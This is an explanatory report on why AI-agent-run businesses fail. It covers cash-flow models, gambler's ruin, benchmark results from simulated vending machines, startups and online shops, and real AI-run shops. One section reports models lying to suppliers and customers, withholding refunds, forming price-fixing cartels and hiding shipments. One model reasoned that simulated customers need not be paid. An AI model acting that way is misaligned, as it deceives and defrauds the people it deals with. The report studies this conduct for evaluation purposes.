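| 14 days, with 10% held for 90 days | $4,200 | 1.2 | 50% every 14 days at first |
| 14 days, with refunds on 10% of orders | $4,200 | 1.2 | 50% every 14 days |

For the first three months, a 10% reserve reduces the agent's cash as much as a 10% refund rate, since either way the agent receives an average of $90 for each order it has filled. After that, the processor starts returning the reserve. At five orders a day, it would by then be holding $4,500 of the agent's money.

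The agent can cope with a 10% reserve because its margin is 40%. If the processor held back 40%, each payout would only replace what the agent had spent, and the agent couldn't grow until the first reserves came back. Even with a 10% reserve, a business with a 5% margin would keep losing cash for months after payouts began, because it would spend $95 on each order and get back $90. At five orders a day, it would need about $8,550 to last until the processor released the first reserves, compared with $6,650 with no reserve.

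A wave of refunds can do more damage because it is sudden. Suppose the agent has been growing as fast as its cash allows. In the third fortnight it fills 46 orders, and half of those customers get refunds because of a mistake in its work. It receives about $2,300 instead of $4,630, so it can afford 2.8 orders a day in the fourth fortnight instead of 5.5. The agent can survive this by filling fewer orders. But if the refunds come after the payout, it may already have spent the money and may owe the processor more than it has.

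### Gambler's ruin

So far, cost and price have been the same for every order. In practice an agent has good and bad weeks, and a run of bad ones can bankrupt it even if it makes money on average. The simplest model of this is gambler's ruin. A firm starts with *k* units of cash. At each step it gains one unit with probability *p* or loses one with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, and it closes when its cash reaches zero.

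Let *r* be the chance that the firm ever falls one unit below its present level. It might lose the next step, with chance *q*. Or it might gain, with chance *p*, in which case it would have to fall by two units, and the chance of that is *r*². So

*r* = *q* + *pr*²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and *q*/*p*. The smaller of the two is the correct one, and *q*/*p* is smaller only when *p* is above one half. To lose all its cash, the firm has to fall by one unit *k* times, so the chance that it eventually closes is

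(*q*/*p*)^*k* if *p* is greater than one half, and 1 otherwise

Lecture notes from Columbia University derive the same result by giving the gambler a target fortune and then letting the target grow without limit. A firm that only breaks even on average (*p* = 1/2) is certain to close eventually, however much cash it starts with.

Suppose an agent has $1,000 and each week either gains or loses $100. With a 55% chance of a gain, it makes $10 a week on average. The table gives the chance that it eventually runs out of money in this case and others.

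| Starting cash | 50% chance of a gain | 51% | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| $1,000 | 100% | 67% | 13% | 2% |
| $2,000 | 100% | 45% | 2% | 0.03% |

The size of the weekly stakes matters as much as the starting cash. If the agent with $1,000 and a 55% chance of winning each week doubles its stakes to $200, its average profit doubles to $20 a week. But its starting cash now covers only five losses in a row instead of ten, and its chance of ruin rises from 13% to 37%. An agent that divides its cash among copies also leaves each copy able to cover fewer losses.

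The model can also show when closures are likely. Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting new venture survival and growth*, give a formula for a version of the model in which cash moves continuously. If a firm starts with cash *c*, gains *m* a week on average, and has weekly results with a standard deviation of *s*, its chance of closing within *t* weeks is

N(−(*c* + *mt*) ÷ *s*√*t*) + e^(−2*mc*/*s*²) × N((*mt* − *c*) ÷ *s*√*t*)

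where N(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For 100 agents that each start with $1,000, make $10 a week on average and have a standard deviation of $100, the formula gives about 1.7 closures in the first half-year, 3.5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and 1.6 in the fourth. Closures rise and then fall, as in Brüderl and Schüssler's "liability of adolescence", although every agent has the same prospects and none of them learns anything.

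### A test on bank records

In *Growth paths and survival chances* (2013), Coad, Frankish and colleagues proposed that a new firm's growth is mostly random and that its survival depends mainly on the resources it has built up. They tested the idea on 6,247 British firms that began trading in the same quarter of 2004, following their sales and survival for six years.

An earlier version, *Growth Paths and Survival Chances* (Coad, Frankish and colleagues, 2011), describes the method in detail, using 5,192 of these young firms. The data came from accounts at Barclays Bank and included very small businesses that official records often miss. The median firm had sales of £39,276 in its first year. By the sixth year, 36% of the firms were still trading, and the median survivor had sales of £48,775.

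To test whether growth was random, the researchers took the 2,184 firms that lasted five years and recorded whether each grew faster or slower than the median in each of four years. That gives 16 possible histories. If growth were like tossing a coin, each history would describe 6.25% of the firms. The actual shares ranged from about 5% to 8%, and 7% of firms beat the median every year, close to what luck alone would produce.

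The paper reports that all 16 of these shares differ significantly from 6.25%, but this seems to rest on an arithmetic mistake. It gives the range expected from chance as 6.11% to 6.39%, while the usual formula gives about 5.2% to 7.3% for 2,184 firms. Fourteen of the shares fall inside the wider range. Growth was therefore closer to random than the paper's test implies, though probably not perfectly random.

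Survival was much less random. About 9% of firms that had grown slowly for two years and then quickly for two closed in the sixth year, compared with about 26% of those that had grown quickly first and then slowly. Firms with higher initial sales had lower closure rates, and their closures peaked about two years after they started, much later than among smaller firms. Gambler's ruin predicts this, since a firm with more resources takes longer to lose them.

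One of Coad and colleagues' results conflicts with the simplest form of the model, in which a firm's survival depends only on its present cash and not on its history. Of two firms the same size, the one that had grown more in the past was more likely to survive. They suggest that an owner whose sales have been falling may become discouraged and close, while the owner of an equally large but growing firm carries on. Another possible explanation is that they measured size by sales, which are only a rough guide to cash. A growing firm may have more money in the bank than a shrinking firm with the same sales.

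If discouragement is the main reason, an agent might fit the simple model better than a person, because it could carry on after a long decline until its money ran out. The researchers also argue that founders learn little from experience, partly because most people start only one or two businesses. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent with records of hundreds of earlier attempts.

In the 2011 version, volatile sales and overdrafts in a firm's bank records were also better warning signs than the founders' education and previous business experience, which predicted little about survival. Other things being equal, a firm that had exceeded its agreed overdraft had about 36% lower odds of surviving the sixth year. In the 2016 study, which followed 6,579 of these young firms for ten years, Coad and colleagues found that growth became harder to predict as firms aged, while survival became slightly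 easier to predict. A bank trying to predict which agent businesses were about to close would therefore do better to look at their accounts than at their business plans.

### How much cash small firms have

Most small firms don't have much cash to absorb a bad month. JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Cash is King* analyzed more than 470 million transactions by 597,000 small businesses between February and October 2015. The median business had 27 "buffer days", meaning its cash balance would cover its usual bills for 27 days if no more money came in.

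Other figures from the same bank are lower. JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Small business cash liquidity in 25 metro areas* reports that half of firms had fewer than 15 buffer days, and only 40% had more than three weeks. The median was 18 days in San Francisco and 11 in Atlanta. For newer data on 2.1 million businesses operating in 2025, a headline in Coleman Report's trade newsletter, *Main Street Monday*, gives an average of 18 days. The samples differ, so these numbers don't show whether buffers have grown or shrunk.

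The agent with $1,000 and 1.2 orders a day spends about $71 a day, so it starts with 14 buffer days, much like an ordinary small firm in those cities. At five orders a day, it has just over three. But buffer days count only cash in the bank, and many human owners can also use a credit card, a bank loan or their own savings.

Uneven cash flow is among the most common financial challenges that firms report, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026). This set of charts accompanies the *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), which draws on 6,525 responses from firms with 1 to 499 employees, gathered in the autumn of 2025. Rising costs were by far the most common financial challenge, and reaching customers and increasing sales was the most common operational challenge, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Fed survey small business optimism wanes as performance metrics hold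 steady* (2026). The survey used a convenience sample, made up of firms that could be reached rather than firms chosen at random, and it excluded firms without employees.

### Does faster payment help?

Surveys can't show whether late payment holds firms back, because firms that wait longer to be paid may differ in other ways. A 2011 US government reform called Quickpay provided a better test. The government buys about $100 billion of goods and services directly from small firms each year, and it typically used to pay them one to two months after approval, according to a World Bank blog post. Quickpay sped up these payments by 15 days. If it applied to all $100 billion, contractors would have had about $4.1 billion more in hand at any time, without selling anything extra.

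In *Can Paying Firms Quicker Affect Aggregate Employment?*, Jean-Noël Barrot and Ramana Nanda compared employment growth across counties and industries over the next three years. Payroll rose by 10 cents for each dollar the government paid sooner, and two-thirds of the increase came from new hires. This suggests that many of the firms had profitable work for more people but couldn't pay them while waiting for the government's money.

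Part of this growth came at the expense of other firms. The later journal version, Barrot and Nanda's *The employment effects of faster payment*, found that faster payment raised total employment, but that the effect was close to zero where workers were scarce, because the contractors were hiring people whom other local firms would otherwise have employed. An agent doesn't compete for workers in this way, though agents with faster payouts might still take customers from one another. The study measured hiring rather than survival, so it is only indirect evidence that faster payment keeps firms open.

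### Failures that spread through unpaid bills

A firm that gives its customers time to pay can also lose the money altogether. Suppose the agent lets one client run up a bill for 20 orders, or $2,000, and the client goes bankrupt before paying. The agent has lost the $1,200 it spent on the work and needs the profit from 30 more orders to replace it. If it can't pay its own bills in the meantime, its suppliers bear the loss.

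In *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure*, Jacobson and von Schedvin (2015) studied how often this happens, using complete records of what failed firms owed their suppliers. The larger a supplier's loss, the higher its own risk of bankruptcy. Suppliers lost future sales as well as the money they were owed. Jacobson and von Schedvin concluded that failures spreading this way account for a significant part of all bankruptcies.

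Credit between firms can also prevent failures. *Curbing Shocks to Corporate Liquidity* (Amberg, Jacobson and colleagues) examines firms that lost money when a cash-transport company collapsed after a fraud. This was a useful test because the losses had nothing to do with how well the firms were run. The firms took more credit from their suppliers and gave less to their customers, which together made at least as much difference as using their own cash.

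An agent that collects payment by card and pays in advance for everything it uses would rarely lose money when a client goes bankrupt or cause a supplier to lose money. But it couldn't ask its suppliers to wait for payment during a bad month.

### Credit, spending and settlement for an agent

Lack of credit is probably an agent's greatest disadvantage here. Among firms in the Federal Reserve survey, 62% regularly used credit cards, 44% used lines of credit and 38% used credit from suppliers, according to Coleman Report's *Main Street Monday — The Financing Dilemma*. The agents in Andon Labs' November 2026 trial had debit cards, which can draw only on money already in the account.

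With a credit card that allowed 30 days to pay, the agent's cycle would be 14 − 30 = −16 days, so its customers' money would arrive 16 days before its own bill was due. It could then take five orders a day with no starting cash, provided the card's limit was at least $9,000. A sponsor could also lend the agent the missing $3,200, which it could repay from profits about 16 days after payouts began. A rogue agent would have difficulty getting either the card or the loan, since a lender wants to know who will repay the debt.

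An agent's main advantage is that it can cut its spending quickly. When sales stop, a human firm still owes wages and rent, while an agent can stop advertising within minutes and use almost no tokens. In the basic gambler's ruin model, every bet is the same size, but an agent can bet less as its cash runs down. Cutting spending helps only if the agent notices the shortage in time and hasn't already committed to expensive work. It still has to pay for hosting, and if it stops advertising, it may not find the customers it needs to recover.

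Some agents could also avoid the payout delay by accepting stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. A stablecoin payment can arrive within minutes, and no card processor can hold part of it in reserve or reverse it. The agent would still need working capital, because it has to pay for advertising before the sale. Suppose each order costs $60, including $40 for advertisements that run a week before the customer buys. With card payouts after 14 days, five orders a day would tie up $5,600. With instant payment they would still tie up $1,400, so the agent with $1,000 could afford only about 3.6 orders a day.

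Instant payment also moves the risk to the customer, who can't ask a card company for a refund if the work is bad. Customers might accept that from a business with a good reputation, but a new agent doesn't have one. If a third party holds the money until the customer is satisfied, the agent has to wait for payment again. An agent that keeps taking cards depends for its growth on a processor that can delay or stop its payouts.

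## AI agents in simulated businesses

Simulating a business is the easiest way to find out whether the causes of failure in human firms also affect AI agents. A program plays the customers, the suppliers and the bank. The agent emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. Each action moves a clock forward, and the program works out what sold. The score is usually the money left at the end. By October 2026, researchers had built such tests around a vending machine, a supermarket and several kinds of online store, according to *AutoVend* (2026), which adds another test.

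### Vending-Bench 2

In Vending-Bench 2, the year-long vending simulation described earlier, the agent tries to turn $500 into as much money as it can. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily site fee for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs added hazards it learned about from real vending machines, such as the one in Anthropic's Project Vend. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Even honest suppliers bargain hard, deliver late and sometimes go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time.

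The table combines the September 2026 leaderboard with three slightly newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure averages five or six runs.

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
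| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| *Estimate for a good human strategy* | | *$63,000* |

Scores vary a lot from run to run, so small differences between closely ranked models mean little, but the overall improvement is much clearer. A straight line fitted to the successive record scores rises by $822 a month. GPT-6 Astra beat the previous record by $4,333, about five months' progress at that rate.

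The $63,000 for a skilled human is an estimate by Andon Labs, and no human has earned it. Andon Labs took the most profitable product that models had found in early runs, a family-size bag of Doritos, and assumed that a good negotiator could buy it at half price and that a careful person could use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock the machine. That gives $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or about $62,000. Andon Labs considers this conservative, since its real machines have sold much more expensive items. But nobody has shown that one person could do all of these things in the same year, so the claim that the best model earns a quarter of what a skilled human would rests on an untested estimate.

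A final balance also shows little about why an agent failed. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates up to four stores on a Chinese online marketplace, therefore scores fraud avoidance and cash flow separately from profit. For most other simulations, the causes can only be found in the logs of what each agent did. In most of the failures in those logs, agents lost track of orders, were cheated, took on too much work or set poor prices. Some agents also just stopped working.

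### Losing track of orders

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) ran the first version of the vending simulation on models that are now well out of date, and some runs broke down spectacularly. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned its $500 into an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but in one of its five runs it sold nothing.

The trouble usually began when a supplier confirmed a delivery for a certain day and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning. The goods often came later in the day, so the attempt failed. A person would have tried again in the afternoon, but many of the agents treated the error as an emergency. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its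 money. It emailed new legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

Limited memory does not fully explain why the agents' sales stopped. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could also save notes. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day its sales stopped. Across nine models the correlation was 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. On average, sales stopped 51 days after the memory filled for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 days before it filled for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nine models are too few for a precise correlation, but a full memory cannot explain why Haiku's sales typically stopped before its memory filled. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

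Andon Labs reports that the best models on Vending-Bench 2 keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, so collapses like these may have become rare among them. The collapses were never very similar to human business failures. People also misread delivery dates, but CB Insights' collection of post-mortems does not list losing track of orders among its twelve reasons startups fail, probably because founders usually notice the mistake before it closes the company.

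### Being cheated

Customers can harm an agent's business as much as suppliers can. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated startup for a year with $200,000 and eight employees. Each agent accepts jobs from six clients, assigns employees to the jobs and pays wages every month. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Missing the deadline costs the agent 35% of the promised fee, on top of the wages it has already paid.

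These clients offer good fees and nothing identifies them in advance, so an agent can avoid them only by noticing that their jobs keep failing. It also has to record this in its notepad, because otherwise it can see only its last 20 turns.

He et al. tested 12 models with three random seeds each. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished with more money than they started with, and each ended with over $1 million on average. Two others made a profit on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. Half of the models accepted jobs from dishonest clients more often than if they had chosen at random, and in two-thirds of the runs the model never listed a client to avoid in its notepad. The three best models recorded which clients to refuse, and accepted jobs from dishonest ones at about a quarter of the next-best model's rate.

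The paper attributes 47% of bankruptcies to dishonest clients, but its table shows 14 bankruptcies, and no whole number out of 14 comes to 47%. The figure may instead be a share of failed jobs. Either way, dishonest clients were the most common reason for failed jobs, as He and colleagues intended when they designed the test.

The closest human equivalent is a contractor whose client keeps adding work for the same fee, or a supplier whose customer never pays. Jacobson and von Schedvin found that losses from unpaid bills do bankrupt real firms. Stinchcombe's point about newness also applies, because a new business must deal with strangers before it knows whom to trust. Real founders can ask around or look up a client's reputation, but the agents in YC-Bench had only their own records, which most of them kept poorly.

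### Taking on too much

In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average of 7.2 jobs in progress at once, while the three best models had between 1.5 and 2.5. Employees who work on several jobs split their time among them, so each job takes longer.

Suppose the whole team could finish any job in five days, and each job is due ten days after the agent accepts it. If the agent accepts four jobs at once and splits the team evenly among them, each takes 20 days and all four are late. If it accepts each job only after finishing the previous one, the four jobs still take 20 days in total, but each is finished five days early.

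Early in one run, Sonnet wrote a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible and a rule to do one job at a time, but on the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting them. Seven of the 17 jobs it failed in that run would have succeeded with the full team. In Grok 4.20, He and colleagues found a similar gap between analysis and action. The model noted that its cash would soon run out, then accepted a job from a client for whom it had never successfully completed one. These failures may be partly due to the researchers' instructions, which told every agent to run several jobs at once when possible.

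This resembles premature scaling in startups and the limit Penrose described, because the eight employees could do only so much work. Copying the agent would not have helped, because the copies would have shared the same employees' time.

### Poor pricing

An agent can also lose money by charging too little or lose customers by charging too much. In the original vending simulation, GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items and the one human tester sold 344, but GPT-4o mini's low prices left it with $582, compared with the human's $844.

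*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger comparison with people. Its agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan. The shop holds no stock. It buys each item from a supplier as soon as a customer orders it, but receives the customer's money only some time after delivery. Like the earlier spreadsheet business, it can therefore run short of cash while making a profit.

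Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each with two frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), and ran every combination three times, for 48 runs. The best combination finished with 27.3% of the average for three people with no experience of online selling.

| Operator and framework | Orders | Profit margin | Final net assets (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,442 | 35.3% | 217,610 |
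| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 1,929 | 46.9% | 59,460 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 3,251 | 40.2% | 52,930 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 996 | 51.3% | 40,890 |
| Kimi K2.6, Hermes | 3,398 | 26.8% | 23,960 |

The people had lower profit margins than most of the agents, but they handled almost five times as many orders as the best agent. Many of the agents had comfortable margins but ran shops that were too small. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, took the most orders of any agent but earned little on each, and nearly a fifth of its orders went wrong. Prices were only one reason for the gap. The people also changed their products with the seasons and moved on to more expensive goods as their cash grew.

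A simple program following fixed rules ended with 24,480 yuan, beating six of the sixteen combinations. Each of the sixteen still more than doubled its starting money on average. An agent can be much worse at business than a novice human and still make a profit, and it only needs to cover its costs to keep running.

Pricing or cost problems came up in 15% of CB Insights' post-mortems of human startups. They are probably the closest match between how startups and AI-run businesses fail, because a wrong price does the same damage whether a person or an AI sets it.

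### Giving up

Some of the agents in MerchantBench gave up while they still had money. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded that its shop could not recover. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods in which it could have acted, although it still had useful options. The three people, by contrast, stayed active all year.

Other agents cut back because of mistaken beliefs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 47 products to three because it decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Demand for each product in the simulation didn't depend on the others, so every removal lost sales. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the final day and stopped adding products with 83 days to go.

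Shi and colleagues found that agents that used their tools more and tried more products tended to end with more money. But activity alone wasn't enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol worked almost without a break under the ReAct framework and still finished with less than a fifth of the human average.

An agent can sit idle whether or not it has bills to pay. When Backlund and Petersson cut the daily fee to zero for GPT-4o mini, its sales didn't rise, and it often got stuck waiting for the next day. An agent that paid for its own hosting would eventually run out of money if it idled like this, but a sponsored agent with no bills could continue for months.

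### Misconduct in pursuit of profit

Several models made money in ways that would be illegal or dishonest in a real business. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged about $8,000 on Vending-Bench 2, lied to suppliers about buying only from them and to customers about refunds, Inc. reported. According to Claude World, the model won a 40% price cut after telling one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month, although it had been buying from competitors. In its review of the year, it listed not paying refunds among its successes.

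Opus 4.6 also organized a price-fixing cartel with its competitors in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Futurism reported on the cartel as well. Price-fixing of this kind is a crime in the United States.

Later models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models had, and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behavior. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that some of this behavior had returned. Claude Fable 5 made up a competing quote to get a lower price from a supplier, and it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. In other simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If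 the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors across its Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In the September tests, Andon Labs found no collusion by Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up past prices, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

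Nobody lost money, since the suppliers and customers were programs, and some of the models identified them as simulated. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It might treat real customers better, but an agent that is honest only with people it believes are real can harm real people it mistakes for simulated ones. Andon Labs had also told the models it would judge them solely on their bank balances. But GPT-5.5 competed under the same rules as Fable 5 and never accepted an offer to collude, so the instructions can't fully explain Fable 5's behavior.

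It is unclear whether the misconduct made the agents more money. The false claim of loyalty clearly did, but Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Fable 5 came last in its Arena games, behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 earned less than its more dishonest predecessor, but this may have had little to do with honesty. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson linked the drop to Anthropic having removed a part of the model's training meant to develop business skills.

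The simulation also omits most of the penalties for misconduct. In the Arena, agents could report misconduct to a management address, but every report got the same automated reply and nobody intervened. In a real shop, a customer who never got a promised refund could complain to the card company, and the agent might lose the ability to accept card payments. Legal and regulatory trouble came up in 18% of the post-mortems of human-run startups, and a dishonest agent would probably have more of it than most startups.

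### How much simulations can show

Researchers can repeat a simulation quickly and cheaply. A simulated year of YC-Bench took Claude Opus 4.6 about 70 minutes and $86 of computing. Researchers can give every model the same clients and prices, and change one condition at a time, as Backlund and Petersson did with the daily fee. They can also restart the same business several times to see how much of its success was luck, which isn't possible with a human company.

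The failure rates themselves mean very little. In YC-Bench, 39% of runs ended in bankruptcy within a year, close to the 41% of all American startups that close in their first year. But He and colleagues chose the share of dishonest clients and the penalty for missed deadlines to make the test suitably hard, and other settings could have produced almost any rate. The large differences between models under identical conditions, and the recognizable mistakes the models made, are more informative.

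Most of these scores also leave out the cost of running the model. MerchantBench counts an agent's cash, deposit, money in transit and money owed by customers as its net assets, and deducts nothing for inference. YC-Bench reports the cost separately, and Opus 4.6 finished with 5% more money than GLM-5 but cost 11 times as much to run. Vending-Bench 2 may be an exception, because *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens among the rules. At 60 to 100 million tokens, the charge would be $6,000 to $10,000, which is as much as many models have left at the end of the year, so it is unclear whether it applies to every token. Andon Labs also plots the real price of each run on a separate chart.

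Starting a business is much easier in the simulation than in reality. The vending agent begins with a bank account, an email address and a site for its machine, and suppliers will take an order from anyone with an account number. No bank asks who owns the business. Card payments arrive within a day, so the agent avoids the long payout delays that can stall a new firm.

The most important simplification is that customers arrive without the agent having to attract them. In the vending simulations, GPT-4o generates a normal price for each product, the number sold per day at that price, and how strongly sales respond to a price change. Suppose a machine sells ten cans of soda a day at $2, and sales fall by 1.5% for every 1% increase in price. At $2.40, it would sell seven. The program then adjusts for the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products, and adds random variation.

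MerchantBench simulates demand more realistically, using a year of sales records for 98,843 real products and adjusting them for the shop's prices and ratings. But after a short build-up, a new shop gets orders at a rate that established sellers achieved, without advertising. An agent could score well in any of these simulations without persuading a stranger to visit its shop. The fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' real-money trial, all of which lost money, had to find their own customers.

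## Real shops and cafés run by AI agents

Several AI agents have run real businesses for months, with customers who can haggle, complain or walk past. The best-documented are Andon Labs' vending machines in offices, shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm. Nobody ran a matching business under a human manager, and Andon Labs often changed the models and tools while the businesses were running. The results therefore show what went wrong in individual cases, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI-run businesses fail.

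### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from employees over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

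The shop lost money, and Anthropic traces the steepest loss to cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal. An employee asked for one as a joke, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid. It also didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, though the six-pack costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

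Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. If it bought a snack for $2 and priced it at $2.50, it would lose about 12 cents on each discounted sale. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Some of Claudius's behavior had no parallel in a human shop. It hallucinated a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it, and then promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out exactly what caused this.

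The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had also given Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering an item, which protected it from customers who changed their minds. A second agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom clothing and other merchandise, much of it at a decent profit.

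People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved every purchase. Anthropic does not mention inference among the shop's costs, so the profits show that Claudius had learned to sell things for more than it paid, but not that it could have covered its own inference costs.

### Models, tools and tired customers

Anthropic made these changes gradually and often together, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the same period suggests that a newer model alone was not enough. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven office machines run by six models. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened.

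One agent in that report ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic used early in the second phase. It announced a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1, and let another customer order $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It estimated that it had promised goods that would cost about $493,000 in return for $40. After a customer asked whether this was sustainable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then canceled orders.

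The better tools and procedures are more directly connected to the improvement. Anthropic made Claudius check costs and delivery times before answering a request, and considers this one of its most effective changes. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The check addresses the mistake behind the metal cubes, and would probably have helped the older model too. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been better than its predecessors at following the procedures, but Anthropic did not test the models separately with the same tools.

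Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another agent called Seymour Cash. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the shop began to make money despite its chief executive.

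Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they had many of the same blind spots. Having one copy of a model supervise another provides little protection against mistakes they are both likely to make. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent noticed a problem, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds. Another employee told them that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

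The customers also changed. After months of trying to get free or very cheap goods, Anthropic's employees began to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Less haggling would have helped the shop even if Claudius had learned nothing.

Anthropic then gave reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* their own machine to test the setups from both phases. The reporters had no such fatigue. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). They talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* reports that the free goods included a PlayStation 5.

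The newsroom was an unusually hostile place to do business, because Anthropic had invited the reporters to look for weaknesses. Few ordinary customers would try so hard to exploit a shop, but one that gave away game consoles would soon attract people who would. Simulated suppliers and clients have also cheated agents, as in YC-Bench, but the researchers fixed those tricks in advance, while the reporters could keep inventing new ones until something worked.

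### Andon Market

Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, a prosperous part of San Francisco. Its agent, Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000 and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and interviewed the staff (Stan, 2026, *The AI store manager fired its first human*).

SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that Luna, the AI agent running the shop, failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day. The founders said from the start that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative, according to the same article. Luna, however, predicted a profit within three months, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported. Early accounts in Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* put spending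 on stock at about $15,000 and sales at about $2,000.

Few people wanted the goods. A reporter who visited in the first weeks found many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms, no price tags and no sign on the front of the building, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the shop opened, its AI claimed growing revenue, a book club and consignment deals with local artists. Consignment suits a business short of cash because the shop pays the artist only after a sale. The AI also acknowledged that some customers came out of curiosity about it, which would not be enough to sustain the shop through a three-year lease.

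By September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. A reporter from SFGate, a local news site, found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to Slashdot. To buy a soda, a customer had to order it from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter. In the hour before another reporter interviewed the same clerk, two customers came in and neither bought anything.

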